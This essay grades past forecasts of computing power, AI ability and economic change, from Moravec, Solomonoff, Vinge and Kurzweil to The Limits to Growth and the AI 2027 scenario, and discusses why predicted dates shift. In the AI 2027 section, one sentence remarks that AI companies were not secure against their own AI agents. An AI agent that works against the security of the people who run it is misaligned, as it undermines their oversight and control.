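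| When he made the estimate | Operations a second to match a brain | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | In about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | About 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

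The two early dates depended on large government projects that never happened. The later ones assumed only that computing would keep getting cheaper, and they have done well. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, describes an Apple computer that cost a little over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations a second. Moravec's forecast from the mid-1980s therefore came true at the early end of his range. His later forecast also looks reasonable. At the H100's price, 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $3,000 in 2024, and if prices halve every two and a half years, the same computing power will cost $1,000 in about 2028.

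Moravec's figures also show that Solomonoff was partly lucky. In the mid-1980s, a million operations a second cost tens of thousands of dollars, so 10¹⁵ operations a second would have cost at least $10 trillion, a million times Solomonoff's figure. But prices then halved about every year and a half, not every four years as he had assumed, so the two errors almost cancelled out. The comparison is rough because AI chips do simpler calculations than the computers of the 1980s.

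The hardware dates are of little use for predicting when machines would become intelligent. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10¹³ operations a second, Moravec's earlier estimate for a whole brain. Human-level AI did not follow, though Moravec noted that roboticists could not use such machines, and by then he had raised his estimate to 10¹⁴.

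Moravec also gave different dates for hardware and ability. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the hardware needed to match the brain in the 2020s. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. AI already does more than start to rival people in mathematics and programming, but robots remain far behind people at most physical work, so no single date fits both.

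### Vinge's window

In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept his 1993 window of 2005 to 2030 for the singularity, which he called the most likely outcome for the fairly near future, short of a catastrophe. He thought people might have learned more about the years leading up to it, but not about the world afterwards.

Vinge's early limit held, since the event did not happen before 2005. His late limit, the end of 2030, is four years away, and the forecast could still succeed with years to spare if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. But a wide window makes success easier. If Vinge had thought the event equally likely at any time from the start of 2005 to the end of 2030, he would have given it an 85% chance of happening by now, and it has not happened. An arrival in 2029 would be inside the window but more than a decade after its midpoint, the end of 2017.

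He based his forecast mainly on improvements in computer hardware, which did continue. In 2010 he judged that hardware was still following Moravec's projections. Since 1993 he had also allowed for routes to a singularity other than AI, including computer networks combined with people, and brains enhanced by technology. This made the forecast harder to refute, because success on any route would count.

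### Kurzweil's hardware

It is too early to judge Ray Kurzweil's main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, but his shorter-term predictions can now be checked.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. He estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He thought the doubling time of computing power per dollar had shrunk from three years in the early twentieth century to one year, and he expected growth to keep speeding up.

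Growth in computing power per dollar slowed down. At the H100's price, $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations a second in 2024, about 600 times less than Kurzweil had predicted. He had assumed that computers would switch to a type of calculation, suited to imitating neurons, that was at least 100 times cheaper. With a 100-fold saving, his prediction would still have been too high by a factor of six, and chips of that kind have not become the norm.

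Kurzweil wrote that even a large error in the brain estimate would shift the date by only a few years. With yearly doubling, a 600-fold shortfall would delay it by about nine years. With a doubling time of two and a half years, the delay would be 23 years, which moves his date from 2023 to about 2047.

Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several futurists' predictions, thinks Kurzweil paid too much attention to the shape of the curve and too little to how chips work. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu recalls that engineers at the time expected the fastest growth to be temporary because shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Undergraduate courses already taught this.

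AI nevertheless advanced quickly, because companies spent far more on computing. Kurzweil had included growing spending in his model, but his dates for brain-level computing were based on what $1,000 would buy. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will have been right about the date even though computing costs hundreds of times more than he expected.

### Who grades the predictions

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. He graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade them independently and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil*. Volunteers later graded the 2019 predictions, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

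| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers, as reported by Slashdot | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | A list from Wikipedia | 7% | Not given |

The number of predictions for 2009 differs because the graders divided the same text differently. One passage predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel while local roads remain conventional. A grader who counts this as two predictions will mark the one about local roads correct even if nobody builds an intelligent road.

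The graders also disagreed about what the predictions meant. Kurzweil had predicted that people would carry out at least half of all transactions online, and he marked this correct partly because computers handle huge numbers of financial trades. A reader who took "transactions" to mean purchases in shops would probably have marked it wrong. He had also predicted that the greatest gains would continue to be in the stock market. The Dow Jones index began 1999 a little under 10,000 and ended 2009 a little over it, and he marked the prediction partially correct.

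Kurzweil fairly complained that his critics were selective. One discussed only eight of his 147 predictions and called five of them false. Armstrong avoided this problem by having volunteers grade every prediction, and they still gave Kurzweil about half the score he had given himself. Armstrong considered 30% much better than chance because many of the predictions were specific, and he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

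Futurists often give their own predictions high marks. In the post *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another professional futurist rates 66% of their own forecasts as correct and a further 22% as essentially correct.

The volunteers unanimously judged five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 false, all of them about lifelike virtual presence or touch. They gave their highest marks to his predictions that a human underclass would remain an issue and that privacy would remain a political issue. In both cases he predicted that an existing problem would continue, which is usually safer than predicting upheaval, though few people in 1999 would have foreseen how much data companies would store about everyone's movements.

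### The faster economy that did not come

In the same 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. He expected the underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every decade. A rate of 3.5% in 2001 would then become 7% in 2011 and 14% in 2021.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) compared Kurzweil's claim with the record from 2002 to 2024. Yearly growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints of the essay.

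In 2010, he cited growth of 21% between 1999 and 2009 to show that he had correctly predicted "continuous economic expansion". That is 1.9% a year, while steady growth of 3.5% a year would have given 41%. His figures supported the weak prediction that the economy would expand, but they already refuted his stronger one.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil argues that the gap exists because official statistics miss the value of free products. He estimates that social media alone give American users more than $1 trillion of benefit a year. Even if that is right, the benefit is a one-time increase in the level of output, spread over many years, and the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for free online content is far too small to close the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that governments cannot tax benefits that never appear as income, so growth of this kind would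 not pay off public debt.

The economist Arnold Kling doubted the prediction when it was new. He accepted that machines might improve quickly but questioned whether people would want ever faster change, an obstacle he called "adoption drag". He did not think Kurzweil's scenario was much more reliable than the "doomsday scenario" of 25 years earlier.

### A collapse predicted for the same decades

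The best-known doomsday scenario of the 1970s also combined several growth curves. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, used a computer model called World3, in which population, industrial output, food, pollution and natural resources all affect one another. In its standard run, industry uses up the cheapest resources and has to put more and more capital into extracting the rest. Too little capital remains to replace worn-out factories, and industrial output starts to fall in the early decades of the twenty-first century. Population peaks later and then falls.

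The researchers presented these runs as patterns of behaviour and did not claim to predict exact years. The turning points fall close to the dates others give for a technological singularity, but the model predicts nearly the opposite outcome.

Population and industrial output grew for decades much as the World3 model had projected. This is weak evidence for the collapse it also projected, because many models would have projected growth. In 2020 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared several World3 scenarios with recent data. In two of the closest matches, growth stopped within a decade or so. One scenario then led to collapse, while the other, which assumed rapid technical progress, led to a milder decline. Data from before the turning point could not clearly distinguish the two scenarios, just as the ceiling of a logistic curve cannot be determined from early data.

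In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better. The model still predicted a collapse, but most of the peaks became higher and moved a few years later. World output is still growing, so the predicted downturn has yet to be tested. If a second recalibration moved the peaks later again, it would be a bad sign for the model, because a model can always be refitted with a later peak when growth continues past the predicted one.

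### The habit of predicting AI in 15 to 25 years

In a 2012 study of past AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found little difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, or between predictions current at the time and those that had already failed.

A date about 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to seem important and far enough away that few people will check whether the prediction came true. If forecasters in every decade choose such a date, the choice reflects how people make forecasts more than it reflects the state of AI.

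AI Impacts later corrected and regrouped the collection, and the result about experts became less clear. Researchers working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Grouping both together as "experts" had hidden this difference. People who think general AI is near may be more likely to work on it, so the difference does not show which group knows more.

The collection may also overrepresent early dates, because it consists of public statements, and a person who expects AI within 20 years has more reason to publish a date than one who expects it in 200. AI Impacts thought this made public predictions earlier than surveys, though probably by less than a decade at the median. The comparison with failed predictions may also mislead, because only predictions with early dates have had time to fail.

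The forecasts of late 2026 differ from earlier ones in that they can be checked soon. Lifland and colleagues consider a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, about a year away, though they could still be wrong.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, with dates, of how AI might develop. It can be graded while events are still unfolding because it includes many intermediate steps. In August 2026 the group judged that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which means that events had fallen about two to five months behind over 16 months.

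The project's forecasters thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They had put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and an index of AI ability put the gap at about seven months. Their estimate that China had 12% of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable, although they had no good data on this.

The section on mid-2026 did worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritises computing power, but the forecasters had seen no sign of either. The scenario's leading company also protects itself against organised criminals and disgruntled employees, but the real companies were not secure even against their own AI agents.

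The forecasters' largest numerical error concerned how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase. They counted this as an error, though they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but changing the measure after seeing the result is how Kurzweil's self-grading went wrong.

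Like Kurzweil, they graded themselves, and the score depends on their choices. They left out some older predictions and one they could not measure. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began, which made actual progress look slower. Even so, an error of a few months is small compared with the errors in most of the predictions above, though the test was easier because it covered only 16 months.

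### Forecasts that were too cautious

In August 2025, Benjamin Todd forecast a score of 97% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in 2030. Models had reached the top of the scale by September 2026, so his forecast was about four years too late. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, little more than a year after that tier's release. Epoch AI has since moved on to a set of 50 unsolved research problems, and in September it counted six as solved by AI.

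Todd's error shows that even people who expect fast AI progress can underestimate it. Some sceptics made much worse predictions. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this with some consistency within a few months, and LeCun now expects AGI in "several years".

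Forecasts in surveys of researchers have also moved earlier. AI Impacts asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060. A year later, with 2,778 people taking part, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier.

The answers also depended heavily on how the question was framed. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 69 years later, in 2116. Every occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had not worked out a consistent view, which is a reason not to treat either date as an expert measurement.

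Company leaders and forecasting groups have also moved their dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in autumn 2024 that AGI could be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. In January 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the arrival of "strong AGI" in 2033, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in November the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

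### Which claims have done best

The table applies the three counts to the main predictions.

| Prediction | Input trend | Ability and its date | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Price for 2025 close, through two opposite errors | Slightly later than his likely range | Open until 2036 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s and later | On schedule | Early in mathematics, late in robotics | No dated claim graded here |
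| Vinge, 1993 | Steady growth continued | Open until the end of 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 to 2001 | Computing about 600 times dearer than predicted | Mostly wrong for 2019; 2029 still open | Economic growth did not speed up |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Growth continued as projected | None | Downturn not yet seen |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Little data on China's computing power | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace | Wrong on China's response and public concern |
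| Todd, 2025 | None | About four years too late | None |

Predictions about input trends have done best overall, but Kurzweil's hardware predictions are a large exception. He assumed that a growth rate that had risen for a century would keep rising, whereas Moravec extended a falling price. One reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* even thought Kurzweil had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation, than on hardware and biology, where he had overestimated the changes.

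Older forecasts of ability were usually too early, while several made since 2022 were too late, so a forecaster cannot correct for the error by always adding or subtracting a few years.

Predictions about society have the worst record when they involve a large change by a set date. Kurzweil's prediction of faster growth and the scenario's prediction of a Chinese national project both failed, and both depended on people reacting to the technology in a particular way. A government's response may depend on a few decisions, whereas a chip's price depends on thousands of engineers whose successes and failures partly average out. Kurzweil similarly claims to predict the price and capacity of information technology, but not which company or technical standard will win.

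Seven predictions are too few to prove a rule, and several of the most important ones are still unresolved. The predictions also covered different lengths of time, with some capability forecasts spanning one or two years and most forecasts about society spanning decades.

### Failed prophets and lucky ones

People remember predictions that came true, so a list of famous forecasters is a poor sample for judging how accurate dated predictions are. Suppose 100 people each choose a year for the arrival of AGI, spread evenly over 50 years. Two of them will choose the correct year and about ten will be right to within two years, even if they all chose at random.

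Luu tried to avoid selection bias by taking names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists before checking their records. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score. Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, but chose those people from memory, which could reintroduce the bias.

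*The track record of futurists seems fine* assesses three science-fiction writers more favorably. Isaac Asimov got about half of his predictions right, often 30 years or more ahead. Arthur C. Clarke did about as well, though his successes were less impressive, and Robert Heinlein got about 35% right. However, there is no clear standard for a good score.

The percentage of predictions that came true means little unless we know how hard they were to get right. In Luu's comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions. If unusual events happen 5% of the time, someone who always bets against them will be right 95% of the time without foreseeing anything. Related predictions can also inflate a score. A thousand predictions about computer speed, one for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, would nearly all succeed or fail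 together.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He began grading them annually with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). This method is safer because the whole list was public from the start, so he cannot quietly drop the failures.

### What a moving date shows

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. The milestones in the table differ slightly, since a superhuman coder is a little more capable than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is more capable than either.

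| When | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, the project's model | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, Eli Lifland's own median | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder, a new model | 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all the update's forecasters | Likely in 2027 |

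A predicted date can move later without the forecaster having made a mistake, though critics often treat the move as a sign of failure. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance in each year until it happens. The median date is then always 3.1 years away, so it moves one year later for every year in which nothing happens, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. If nothing happens for ten years, the 20% estimate begins to look wrong, because it implied only an 11% chance of such a long wait.

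A prediction is more suspicious if its date is pushed back faster than this. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. Luu notes that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. It had moved 18 years in 15, so it was now 13 years away instead of ten. American life expectancy had been rising by only about 0.2 years a year.

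The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier, as one would expect of forecasters who respond to evidence, since they should already have made any revision they could foresee. But the size of the changes shows how little the dates can be relied on. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that 2030 looked more accurate for a superhuman coder than the model's date of December 2028. Three months later, he and his colleagues thought an AI more capable than a superhuman coder was likely in 2027.

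METR's report on Anthropic may justify that change, but it does not make the new date much more certain than the old one, because another report could move the date just as far. A forecaster whose median shifts by two or three years within a few months should allow for errors at least that large.
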